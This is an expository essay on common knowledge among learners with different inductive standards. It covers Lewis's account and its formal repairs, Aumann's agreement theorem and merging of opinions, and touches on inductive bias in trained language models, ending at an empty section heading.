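# Common knowledge from a shared witness among learners with different inductive standards, and what it implies for agreement among AI systems

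## What it means for several learners to know something together

A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the idea to explain how people coordinate when nobody wants to act alone. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). He traced common knowledge to a publicly available state of affairs and the standards people use to draw conclusions from it. Most later theories kept the endless levels of knowledge but left out the standards. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, restores the standards.

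Suppose several scientists want to confirm a new hypothesis together. They work in different laboratories, each equipped for a different set of experiments. To keep the work blind, the laboratories generally forbid them to communicate. Each scientist may also retract only a limited number of times, and after that must stop inquiring and suspend judgement for good. The scientists therefore need a plan for when each of them should affirm the hypothesis and when to hold back, based only on their own results. The plan has to guarantee that they all settle on the same verdict and that they never settle on affirming the hypothesis if it is false.

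Only the verdict a laboratory finally settles on counts. It may affirm the hypothesis in March, withdraw in May and affirm it again in June, as long as it stays within its allowance. Holding back is different from denying. If everyone always held back, nobody would be wrong, but the plan would be useless, so Namachivayam also requires at least one possible situation in which all of them settle on affirming. A scientist who settles on affirming is heavily penalized if the hypothesis is false, or if it is true and some colleague fails to settle on affirming it too. Strong results in one laboratory are therefore not enough. The scientist there also needs some assurance about what the others will conclude, but cannot see their experiments or ask them.

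### Three senses of agreement

In the weakest sense, people agree when they give the same answer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. They would all give the same answer if asked, yet each may think that she alone knows. Agreement is stronger when each also knows what the others would answer. With common knowledge, each also knows that the others know this, and so on without end. If one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again, the class goes directly from matching answers to common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

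In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) use two hikers to show why the remaining levels of knowledge matter even after each person knows that the others agree. Agnes and Bertram are climbing a mountain by different routes. They have agreed to sleep in the hut at the base if the weather turns bad and at the top otherwise, and they have split the camping gear between their packs, so neither can safely be at the top alone. Both see a thunderstorm coming. Bertram texts Agnes that they should meet at the base. The signal is poor, so he asks her to confirm, and her confirmation reaches him.

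Agnes and Bertram now both know about the storm, and each knows that the other knows, Agnes because she read his message and Bertram because he read her reply. But Agnes cannot tell whether her reply arrived. If it did not, Bertram does not know that she has heard from him, and he may climb to the top so as not to leave her there alone. In that case she should climb too. So going down is not safe for her, even though her reply did arrive.

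Sending more messages does not remove the doubt, and only common knowledge would make the descent safe. Suppose that some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sent the last message does not know that it arrived. From the sender's point of view, one fewer message may have got through, which by assumption is too few. So the sender stays away from the base, which contradicts the assumption that the number was enough.

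The argument depends on how bad it is for either hiker to be left alone. If Bertram did not mind either of them being stranded, he would go down after sending his text, and Agnes could follow as soon as she read it. The laboratories are in the hikers' position because each must avoid affirming alone. Namachivayam calls their problem "inductive coordinated attack", after an older puzzle about two generals who will lose if only one of them attacks. Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that under any correct plan for that puzzle, the generals have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack.

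Real hikers would probably settle for one or two text messages. Bolander and colleagues studied what happens when people reason that way, in experiments with 802 participants. In their game, two coworkers arrive by bus ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. A player who arrives at 8:50 has to consider that the other may arrive at 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but the other may have arrived at 8:50 and have that same worry. The doubt therefore extends to 8:30 and every earlier bus. The penalty for choosing differently could be up to 921 times the penalty for choosing alike. Players still went for coffee, even with the shallowest levels of knowledge about each other, and penalties did not stop them. People evidently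 ignore the difference between knowing that others know something and having common knowledge of it, and in this game they were penalized for doing so.

People do respond to common knowledge when they have it. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes an online game in which players acted as a butcher and a baker, who could try for a joint profit or earn a smaller but certain one alone. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) reports that more players took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both players or when each learned them separately.

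A finite mind cannot hold an endless list. For ten people, the first four levels alone contain more than 11,000 entries, by the count in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, argue that people usually start from a public event and work out the levels only as they need them. They showed participants videos of, for example, two security guards noticing a coffee spill. When the observers had witnessed an event in plain view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants accepted a statement about their beliefs nested eighteen levels deep, compared with 17.5 per cent when each observer had watched from hiding. Since nobody follows eighteen levels, the participants seem to have grasped that an open event supports any number of them.

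Lewis's publicly available state of affairs plays the same role in his theory, and Namachivayam calls it a witness. The laboratories have no loudspeaker and no spill in plain view, so if they have a witness at all, each must detect it through its own experiments.

### Worlds, propositions and evidence

We can state all this exactly with some simple set theory. A possible world is a complete way things might be, as detailed as the problem requires. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second. A piece of evidence is the set of worlds that a learner who has received it cannot yet rule out.

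Suppose a laboratory watches a tank for a certain kind of particle decay to test the hypothesis that such decays never happen. The detector catches every decay and raises no false alarms. Only the day of the first decay matters here, so we can number the possible worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on by that day, and use ∞ for the world in which no decay ever happens. The hypothesis is the set {∞}, and the proposition that a decay happens within five days is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. After ten days without a decay, the laboratory's evidence is {11, 12, 13, …, ∞}. Each further day without a decay removes one more world, while a decay on day 11 would leave only {11}.

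Evidence in this setting is always true, meaning it never rules out the actual world, and it accumulates. Learners can have different evidence. A second laboratory, whose instrument gives a reading only once a month, starts with the same possible worlds but has ruled out none of them after ten days.

A conclusion is deductive when the evidence entails it. After ten quiet days, the first laboratory can deduce that no decay came in those ten days. It can never deduce the hypothesis, even if it is true, because on every day a decay could still come later. An inductive conclusion goes beyond what the evidence entails. The laboratory might affirm the hypothesis after ten quiet days, prepared to withdraw it if a decay comes on the eleventh. It would then have to retract only once.

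A learner's inductive standards are the norms it uses to draw conclusions that its evidence does not entail. A laboratory that affirms only what it can deduce will never have to retract anything, but it will also never affirm anything about this hypothesis. A laboratory that accepts a single retraction can affirm the hypothesis immediately. In Namachivayam's model, learners' standards differ in how many such changes of mind they allow.

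Propositions about the learners are also sets of worlds. For example, "the second laboratory settles on affirming the hypothesis" is true in some worlds and false in others. The first laboratory can have evidence for or against this proposition, and the second can have evidence about what the first concludes. Every level of the endless list is a set of worlds, so a mathematician can ask in exactly which worlds all the levels hold.

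### Inductive bias in a trained system

AI systems that learn from data also draw conclusions that their data do not entail. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another that fits the data equally well. The term is neutral. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that countless rules fit any set of examples perfectly but disagree about unseen cases, so a learner with no bias would have no way to choose among them.

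A learner's bias can take two forms. Imagine a program that learns to pick out good mangoes by plotting each one as a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other. If the program can only divide the square with a straight line, it has a restriction bias, because it cannot learn a rule that needs a curve. If it can also draw curves but chooses the straight line whenever both fit equally well, it has a preference bias.

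In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become a question that begins "Does my unicorn move". Two rules give that result. One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front. The other moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which is how English works. The two rules agreed on every example question the models saw.

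The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and moving the main one gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Qin and colleagues trained 50 copies on each mixture of data, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All the copies scored 100 per cent on sentences of the familiar kind, so a test on those could not have told them apart. On some mixtures, though, the copies whose behaviour had become stable split on the new kind, with scores clustering near 100 per cent or near 0.

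Engineers cannot determine a network's bias from its design alone. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers still have no precise way to compare the biases of two architectures except by trying them out, and that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, can change what the network learns. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a pretrained network can also have quite different biases from one trained from scratch. Two developers may well, therefore, build systems with different biases and be unable to state the difference. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes measuring a model's biases by fitting it repeatedly to small artificial datasets and seeing which functions it tends to learn.

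An inductive bias affects which generalisation a learner chooses, while a limit on retractions affects how often it can give one up. Both influence what a learner concludes when its evidence is inconclusive, so a theorem about one might be informative about the other. But Namachivayam does not discuss AI training, and anyone who applies the theory to AI systems has to justify doing so.

### The question

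In the tank example, suppose two laboratories watch the same detector. After ten quiet days, they have common knowledge that the ten days were quiet, but they may not have common knowledge that the decay never happens. One laboratory may be willing to conclude this while the other, which accepts no retractions, is not. Even if both conclude it, each must also know that ten days are enough for the other, know that the other knows this about it, and so on. Completely public evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the learners know what each other concludes from it. The scientists in Namachivayam's problem have no detector in common, which makes common knowledge even harder to reach.

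If learners draw conclusions by different standards, can shared evidence still give them common knowledge of something that the evidence does not entail?

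## Lewis's basis for common knowledge, 1969, and the repairs to his derivation

Lewis wrote *Convention* to explain how people keep to customs, such as driving on the right, without having agreed on them. Each driver keeps right because she expects the others to, and they expect the same of her. Lewis wanted to show where expectations about expectations come from without supposing that anyone works through an endless list of them. He argued that a single state of affairs can support the whole list if it meets three conditions.

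One of his examples is an unfinished conversation. Suppose Ann and Ben have been talking. Ann has to leave before they have finished, and she tells Ben that she will come back to the same place tomorrow. Call this state of affairs W, the witness, and let P be the proposition that Ann will come back. W is what Lewis calls a "basis" for common knowledge of P between Ann and Ben if W holds and:

1. Ann and Ben both have reason to believe W.
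2. W indicates to both of them that they both have reason to believe W.
3. W indicates P to both of them.

W indicates something to Ann when having reason to believe W would thereby give her reason to believe that thing.

This example meets all three conditions. Ann and Ben both took part in the conversation, so both have reason to believe that it took place as described. Anyone with reason to believe that two people spoke face to face also has reason to believe that both of them noticed. People who say they will come back usually do, so W gives Ann and Ben reason to believe P. W does not entail P, because Ann might fall ill overnight or might have been lying. Lewis's account therefore covers inductive conclusions too.

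### From three conditions to an endless hierarchy

Here are the first three levels of the hierarchy from Ann's side:

1. Ann has reason to believe W, because she was there.
2. W indicates P to Ann, because she usually does what she says she will do.
3. So Ann has reason to believe P. This is the first level.
4. W indicates to Ann that she and Ben both have reason to believe W, because they spoke face to face.
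5. W indicates to Ann that they both have reason to believe P. (This combines lines 2 and 4, and needs a further premise about Ben.)
6. So Ann has reason to believe that they both have reason to believe P. This is the second level.
7. W indicates to Ann that they both have reason to believe that they both have reason to believe P. (This combines lines 4 and 5, with the same further premise.)
8. So Ann has reason to believe that they both have reason to believe that they both have reason to believe P. This is the third level.

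The same lines hold for Ben. The next level for Ann follows by repeating the last two lines with whatever W was most recently shown to indicate to her. Lewis needs no further assumptions about the conversation itself.

Each level of this hierarchy is a reason to believe. Vromen (2023) explains in *Reasoning with reasons* that a reason to believe is a relation between a person and a proposition, not a mental state. Ben may have reason to believe that Ann expects him to expect her without ever thinking about it. Lewis described the levels as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". He thought that people turn only the first few levels into beliefs, because each level demands more rationality than the last. To believe P, Ann only has to be rational enough to form a belief she has reason to form. To believe that Ben believes P, she also needs reason to think that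 Ben is that rational.

Common knowledge in Lewis's sense also doesn't guarantee that P is true. If Ann changes her mind overnight, she and Ben still had common knowledge in this sense that she would come back. Lewis admitted in 1978 that his term "was unfortunate" for this reason, and some later authors prefer "common reason to believe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a version of his conditions that replaces reasons to believe with knowledge, and the ordinary hierarchy of knowledge follows from that version.

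### The premise that others reason alike

Line 5 does not follow from the three conditions. Suppose Ben takes people at their word, but Ann has wrongly concluded that he ignores spoken promises. W still indicates to both of them that Ann will come back and that they both have reason to believe W. But Ann has no reason to believe that Ben has reason to expect her, so the hierarchy stops for her after the first level.

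Lewis knew that he needed more than the three conditions. He asked for "suitable ancillary premises regarding our rationality, inductive standards, and background information". What W indicates to someone depends on that person's standards and background information, so Ann can predict what W indicates to Ben only if she has reason to believe that his are like hers. Write Rᵢ(X) for "agent i has reason to believe X" and Indᵢ(W, X) for "W indicates X to i". The premise that Lewis uses at lines 5 and 7 is then:

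If Indᵢ(W, Rⱼ(W)) and Indᵢ(W, X), then Indᵢ(W, Rⱼ(X)).

Lewis assumes that if W indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe W, and W also indicates x to her, then W indicates to her that Ben has reason to believe x. Vromen points out that Lewis never derived this from his definition of indication or from his remarks about standards. It has to be taken as an axiom, and most of the later work on Lewis's derivation is an attempt to replace it with something more basic.

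Lewis's premise requires people to share inductive standards only "nearly enough" for W to indicate the same things to them, and the derivation uses only P and the levels built on P. So Ann and Ben can disagree about how to generalise in medicine or politics. They can even reach P in different ways, Ann from what she knows of her own habits and Ben from his experience of other people.

In another respect the premise is more demanding, because people need a reason to think that their standards match. In the example of Ann's mistake, she and Ben did draw the same conclusion from W, but she also needed a reason to think that they would. Such a reason may be misleading. *Frames reasoning and the emergence of conventions* argues that people can understand the same state of affairs differently, hold false beliefs about each other's beliefs and still keep up a convention, as long as nothing they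 experience proves them wrong. A stable pattern of behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the people who follow it have the same standards.

### Why people notice the same patterns

Lewis thought that people have reason to expect others to generalise as they do because people tend to find the same patterns salient, or easy to notice. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, by the economist Sugden, develops this idea from one of Lewis's examples. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. The two speakers could then reconnect only if one called back and the other waited. By custom, the original caller called back.

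Suppose a newcomer to Oberlin has been cut off during four phone calls. She had placed each call, and each time she called back and the conversation resumed. Both "I call back" and "the caller calls back" fit her experience perfectly. But when somebody calls her and the line goes dead, she should call back under the first description and wait under the second. Her past calls don't show which is right, just as the training examples in the experiments of Qin and colleagues didn't show which of two rules for forming questions was right.

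We can always find another rule that fits every call in Oberlin so far, such as "the caller calls back until today, and from tomorrow the caller waits". The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for all induction in 1954. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and "grue", a word he defined so that an emerald found after a certain date must be blue to count. Logic alone gives no reason to expect green emeralds rather than grue ones. Lewis replied that, for customs, people ignore nearly all such alternatives, and that "all of us will mostly notice the same analogies".

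Sugden argues that a person is right to generalise from the patterns that she finds salient, even if she had no prior expectation of finding them. Suppose a woman at a philosophy lecture asks ten men about their place among their mother's sons, and all ten are third sons. By Sugden's rough estimate, about one man in fourteen is a third son, so the chance of ten in a row is of the order of 1 in 250 billion. She should conclude that something other than chance is at work and expect the next man to be a third son too. This inference is justified because very few sequences are salient to her, so chance is very unlikely to produce one of them. Improbability alone would not be enough, since any particular sequence of ten birth orders is very improbable and she would think nothing of most of them.

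On this view, induction depends on the person, because a regularity that one person finds salient may mean nothing to another. Sugden accepts that each may be entitled to different conclusions from the same observations. This need not matter much for a scientist working alone, since people who notice different things may still discover the same laws. But a custom can arise only if the people concerned find the same patterns salient, because each person's guess about the others comes true only if they guess alike. Sugden treats this overlap as an observed fact about human beings. It gives Ann a good reason to think that Ben generalises as she does, but it would not give her a good reason to think the same of a learner whose sense of salience she knows nothing about.

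The newcomer can sometimes do better than follow the first description that comes to mind. If both descriptions occur to her, Sugden advises her to choose "the caller calls back", even if "I call back" seems more natural, because the people of Oberlin are unlikely to all be using a rule that mentions her. She can choose between two generalisations by asking which one other people could be following, without assuming that they see the situation as she does.

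### What it takes for W to indicate P

Proving Lewis's premise requires an exact definition of indication. Lewis wrote that if W indicates X to Ann, then having reason to believe W would "thereby" give her reason to believe X, meaning that her reason to believe W has to contribute something. The obvious translation into logic, "if Ann has reason to believe W, then she has reason to believe X", omits this requirement. It is true whenever Ann already has reason to believe X, so W would indicate to her everything that she already has reason to believe. For example, W would indicate to her that Paris is in France, which she has reason to believe whatever she and Ben talked about.

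The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Peter Vanderschraaf's 1998 version, which uses sets of possible worlds. In this version, W indicates X to Ann when she knows X in every world in which she knows W. Vanderschraaf also assumes that Ann and Ben are "symmetric reasoners" about W, which amounts to Lewis's premise, and the hierarchy follows. The mathematics is simple, but the definition again omits the word "thereby", so every W indicates to Ann anything she knows in every possible world.

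The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden took a different approach in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), an article that reconstructs Lewis's theory around the reasoning that people can actually carry out. On their reading, Ann has reason to believe X when X is true within the logic of reasoning that she accepts as a standard for herself. Its rules can be deductive or inductive. W indicates X to her when one of those rules permits her to infer X from W. They proposed axioms that any such relation should satisfy:

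- If Ann has reason to believe W, and W indicates X to her, she has reason to believe X.
- If W entails X, then W indicates X to her.
- If W indicates X to her and also indicates Y, then it indicates "X and Y".
- If W indicates V to her and V indicates X, then W indicates X.
- If W indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe V, and she has reason to believe that V indicates X to Ben, then W indicates to her that Ben has reason to believe X.

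They call W a reflexive common indicator of P when it meets four requirements. First, whenever W holds, everyone has reason to believe that W holds. Second, W indicates to each person that the others have reason to believe that W holds. Third, W indicates P to each person. Fourth, if W indicates something to one person, she has reason to believe that W indicates the same thing to the others. The fourth requirement makes Lewis's assumption about shared standards an explicit part of the definition.

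The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* sets out their proof line by line. The proof of the second level starts from the fact that W indicates P to Ann. By the requirement about shared standards, she has reason to believe that W indicates P to Ben. W also indicates to her that Ben has reason to believe W. With V taken to be W, the last axiom then implies that W indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe P. Lewis had to assume this result, which is line 5 of his derivation. The same steps lead to every higher level.

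The proof would also go through if the requirement were instead that whenever W indicates something to Ben, Ann has reason to believe that it does. The main article in the Stanford Encyclopedia states the requirement this way, although it calls it a symmetry requirement. The difference matters for learners with different standards because, in the original version, Ann predicts Ben's conclusions by assuming that he reasons as she does. In the other version, she can know that he reasons differently, provided that W still leads him to P and she has reason to believe that it does. Shared standards could give her that reason, but the derivation does not require them.

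Vromen objects that people often have reason to believe two propositions that contradict each other, which Cubitt and Sugden's reading rules out by requiring each person's logic to be consistent. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to believe he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to believe he was not. Vromen also doubts that everyone has reason to believe every logical truth, as they must if their logic includes all the valid rules. The first objection is more serious for a theory of induction, because inconclusive evidence often supports contradictory conclusions.

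In Cubitt and Sugden's later paper, *Common reasoning in games* (2014), each player has her own way of reasoning, but all share another called "common reason". Using common reason, players may conclude that a rational player can choose a given strategy, conclude that she cannot, or reach no conclusion. The paper's models set out the steps in this reasoning, whereas Robert Aumann's models of common knowledge describe only what the players end up knowing. Cubitt and Sugden proved that their models are consistent for any coherent standard of rational choice. Players can therefore differ privately and still reason together, but the modeller has to decide in advance what common reason contains.

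Sillari returned to possible worlds in *A Logical Framework for Convention* (2005). In this framework, Ben has reason to believe whatever is true in every world compatible with his reasons. Each person also has a list of propositions she is aware of, and she actually believes a proposition only if it is on her list and she has reason to believe it. This gives a formal meaning to Lewis's remark that people form only the first few levels of belief, but Sillari takes the lists as given and doesn't explain why people stop where they do.

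According to Vromen, Sillari's definition of indication contradicts one of the framework's axioms. Under the definition, W indicates P to Ben whenever he has reason to believe W and "if W then P" is true in the actual world. Suppose Ann does come back, but Ben's reasons leave open a world in which she promised to and did not. W then indicates P to Ben, so by the axiom he has reason to believe P. But he has no reason to believe P, because it is false in one of the worlds his reasons leave open.

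The contradiction arises in just the kind of case where Ben would need induction, since W is true in both worlds and P in only one. Sillari noted that the definition covers only deductive indication and leaves the agents' other abilities out of account. Even without the contradiction, then, the framework could not represent Ben's step from Ann's promise to her return. (A further paper by Sillari, from 2008, belongs to a debate about whether conventions require common knowledge at all.)

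Vromen proposes to treat reasons as objects that people can combine. If r is Ann's reason to believe W, and s is her reason to believe that W implies P, then r and s form a composite reason to believe P, written s · r. "W indicates P to Ann" now means that she has a reason to believe that W implies P. This restores the word "thereby", because her reason to believe W is part of her reason to believe P.

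Here, the assumption of shared standards is that if Ann has a reason to believe that W implies something, she also has a reason to believe that Ben has a reason to believe that W implies it. Vromen applies this assumption only to P and the levels built on P. So Ann has a reason to believe that if Ben has a reason to believe W, he has a reason to believe P. She already has a reason to believe that W implies that Ben has a reason to believe W. Together, these give her a reason to believe that W implies that Ben has a reason to believe P. Vromen proves by mathematical induction that the argument extends to every level.

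For the proof to work, people need reason to believe only two simple logical truths, one about joining propositions with "and" and one about chaining implications, as well as the rule for combining reasons. The composite reasons grow longer at each level, even though each step is as easy as the one before. Vromen suggests that this added length may be why people need ever more rationality to turn the reasons into beliefs.

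Vromen's logic allows a person to have reasons for two contradictory propositions, as the case of Nixon requires. But it also implies that anyone with a reason to believe each of two propositions has a reason to believe both together. Someone who knows Nixon's religion and his party therefore has a reason to believe that he both was and was not a pacifist. Not everything follows from this contradiction in Vromen's logic, but having a reason to believe something is now a weak condition. Ann and Ben could have the whole hierarchy of reasons for P and another for not-P, and the logic does not determine which they would come to believe.

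### Putting the account to use

Even a sound derivation does not show Ann how to find out that the conditions hold. Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt (2024) tackled this problem for software agents in *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning*. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others perceive and believe. Their agent records its own perceptions and beliefs. It also models what "any fool" in a group, such as all the citizens in a city's public square, perceives and believes. Inside that model is another model of what any fool thinks any other fool perceives and believes. The phrase "any fool" comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy.

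The agent has rules for adding beliefs to these models. Here W is a set of perceptions, which indicates P when the rules yield a proof tree that leads from W to P. The agent cannot check the requirement about shared standards directly, since it covers infinitely many levels. Cranefield and colleagues proved that the requirement holds at every level if the two models of other agents have the same structure. In their demonstration, an agent with only these two models correctly infers that the information on a public monument is common knowledge.

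This lets a program test Lewis's conditions, but only against its own assumptions about the other agents. A programmer has to supply the rules for what those agents will infer from what they see. If some of them follow different rules, the two models can still match, and the agent running the test will wrongly conclude that there is common knowledge. Because "any fool" represents everyone at once, the test also cannot represent a group whose members generalise differently.

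A different doubt is whether ordinary public facts ever become common knowledge. The philosopher Harvey Lederman devised a case in which two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with one whose mast is 300 cm tall. If the new mast is taller than the old one and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone, or when the new mast is no taller, loses $100. Both players can see the boat and each other's faces, so the fact that the new mast is taller than 100 cm seems as public as a fact can be.

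But nobody can judge a height exactly. Suppose the margin of error is 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 280 cm tall to him. After twenty steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they do not have common knowledge, in the ordinary sense, that the mast is taller than 100 cm. As with the hikers on the mountain, a small doubt about the other person grows with each level, even though the players here have unlimited powers of reasoning.

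Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, reply that the fact is still common knowledge in Lewis's sense, because someone can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out that it is false. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 290 cm tall, and he has reason to believe that if it were, Columba would have reason to place its height between 280 and 300 cm. But he has no reason to believe that the mast is 290 cm tall, so he cannot infer from this that Columba has reason to place it in that range, and the chain of doubts does not give him reason to believe the possibilities in it.

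They support this with a model in which each player ranks the possible heights by plausibility. A player knows only what is true at every height she has not ruled out, but has reason to believe whatever is true at the most plausible one. When the mast is 300 cm tall, both players find 300 the most plausible. Roman therefore has reason to believe that Columba has reason to believe the mast is 300 cm tall, and the same holds at every higher level. But the heights each thinks possible for the other move down by 10 cm at a time. The hierarchy of reasons to believe therefore differs from the hierarchy of knowledge, even with the same players and boat.

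This is encouraging for inductive learners, because a hierarchy of reasons can survive doubts that destroy the matching hierarchy of knowledge. But Bozdag and Roy assume shared standards. Their condition C4 is that if reason to believe W gives one player reason to believe something, she has reason to believe that it does the same for the other. They assume that C4 holds for Roman and Columba, and the formal model does not represent it separately. They also observe that standards include defeasible inferences, which further evidence can overturn, and that a more precise account would need a logic for these, but they do not develop one.

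### When standards differ

Lewis's phrase "nearly enough" leaves open how far two people's standards can differ before W stops being a basis for common knowledge. Answering that requires describing each standard independently of the conclusions it produces, so that the two can be compared. Cubitt and Sugden give each person a set of inference rules, but a list of rules provides no scale for judging whether one person's standards are stricter than another's, or how close they are.

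In Lewis's terms, the ten quiet days on the two laboratories' shared detector indicate the hypothesis only to the laboratory that accepts a retraction, so they are not a basis for common knowledge of it. Lewis's theory does not settle whether some other state of affairs could be a basis for both laboratories, or whether the answer would change if both accepted retractions but one accepted more of them. Answering these questions requires a definition of indication that accounts for how often a learner is prepared to change its mind, such as the one Namachivayam gave in 2026.

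## Common knowledge without a witness, 1976 to 2024: agreement theorems and the coordinated attack

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann defined common knowledge without specifying what produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so independently of Lewis. His definition uses a set of possible worlds and a partition for each person. The partition divides the worlds into cells, and the person cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell. She knows P when P is true in every world in the cell that contains the actual world.

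Aumann's paper has an example with four equally likely worlds, pictured here as the rolls of a four-sided die. Alice learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), so her cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Bob learns only whether it is a 4, so his cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Suppose the roll is 1. Alice and Bob both know that it is not a 4, but this is not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out a 3, and if it were a 3, Alice could not rule out a 4, so Bob does not know that Alice knows it is not a 4.

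We can find what Alice and Bob do have common knowledge of by building a set of worlds, M. It starts with the actual world. Each round then adds every world that Alice or Bob cannot tell apart from one already in M, until there is nothing left to add. On Aumann's definition, P is common knowledge when it is true in every world in M. Each round matches one level of "everyone knows that". In the example, M contains all four rolls, so Alice and Bob have common knowledge only of what is true whatever the roll.

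Like Lewis's witness, M is known to everyone whenever it is true. But M has to entail P, not just indicate it as Lewis's witness does, so inductive standards have no place in the definition. The two laboratories will therefore never have common knowledge, in Aumann's sense, that the decay never happens, however long they watch their shared detector.

### The agreement theorem and the common prior

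Aumann handled inconclusive evidence with probabilities. Each person has a prior, which assigns a probability to every world before any evidence arrives. Once she learns which cell she is in, her posterior probability for a proposition is the share of that cell's probability that belongs to worlds where the proposition is true. Aumann's theorem is that two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that if their posteriors for a proposition are common knowledge between them, those posteriors are equal.

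The theorem requires more than that each know the other's posterior. Let X be the proposition that the roll is 1 or 4, and suppose again that it is 1. Alice's posterior for X is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's because it would be the same if the roll were 2. Bob knows Alice's because it would be the same whatever the roll. But Bob cannot rule out a 3. If the roll were 3, Alice would think it might be 4, in which case Bob would be certain of X. Bob's posterior is therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem does not apply.

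If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their posteriors, they soon agree. Bob learns nothing from Alice's first "1/2". When he answers "1/3", it becomes common knowledge that the roll is not a 4. If the roll were a 3, Alice would now know it and change her answer to 0. She repeats "1/2", so Bob rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 himself. The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement if there are only finitely many things each person could have learned.

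The proof of Aumann's theorem is short. Let p be the common prior, and let a and b be Alice's and Bob's posteriors for X. M consists of whole cells of Alice's partition. Since her posterior is common knowledge, it is a in every one of those cells, so for each such cell C:

p(X and C) = a × p(C)

Adding these equations over all her cells in M gives p(X and M) = a × p(M). The same sum over Bob's cells gives p(X and M) = b × p(M). So a and b both equal the prior probability of X given M.

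The last step works only because the same p appears in both sums. If Alice's prior is p and Bob's is q, then a and b are the probabilities of X given M under p and q respectively, and they need not be equal. Ziv Hellman proved in 2013 that nearly matching priors lead to nearly matching posteriors when the posteriors are common knowledge, but this is of little use to people whose priors are far apart. A prior determines how strongly evidence supports any conclusion that the evidence does not entail, so assuming a common prior amounts to assuming that everyone has the same inductive standards.

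### The same evidence with different priors

Suppose two observers watch someone toss a coin that lands heads with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.9. The first observer gives the biased coin prior odds of 1:1 and the second gives it 1:99. A head is 1.8 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one, so each head multiplies both observers' odds by 1.8. If every toss lands heads, their probabilities that the coin is biased are:

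| Heads in a row | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.991 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.9999 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.999 |

If the observers have common knowledge of each other's priors, after three heads they have common knowledge that they disagree. Talking will not resolve the disagreement, since both have seen the same evidence. Suppose each affirms that the coin is biased once their own probability of bias passes 0.99. The first observer does so at the eighth head and the second at the sixteenth, so in between only the first affirms the bias, even though they share the same public evidence.

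By the twentieth head the disagreement hardly matters. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this happens very generally. Let P and Q be two people's priors over all infinite sequences of observations. The condition, which mathematicians call absolute continuity, is that any event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. If it holds, then with P-probability 1, as the number n of shared observations x₁, …, xₙ grows,

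the largest value of |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)| over all events E tends to 0.

In other words, the person with prior P is certain that the two of them will eventually make almost the same predictions about everything still to come. The two coin observers meet the condition in both directions because neither rules out either coin. A third observer who gives the biased coin zero probability does not, and she would still expect heads half the time after a thousand heads in a row.

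The theorem does not give a time by which opinions will have merged. An observer who started with odds of one to a million would need 32 heads to pass 0.99, and however many heads come up, an observer with a sufficiently sceptical prior would need more. So if the first observer has no idea how sceptical the second was at the start, she cannot tell from any run of heads that the second now agrees. Their opinions can therefore merge without the agreement being common knowledge between them.

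### The coordinated attack

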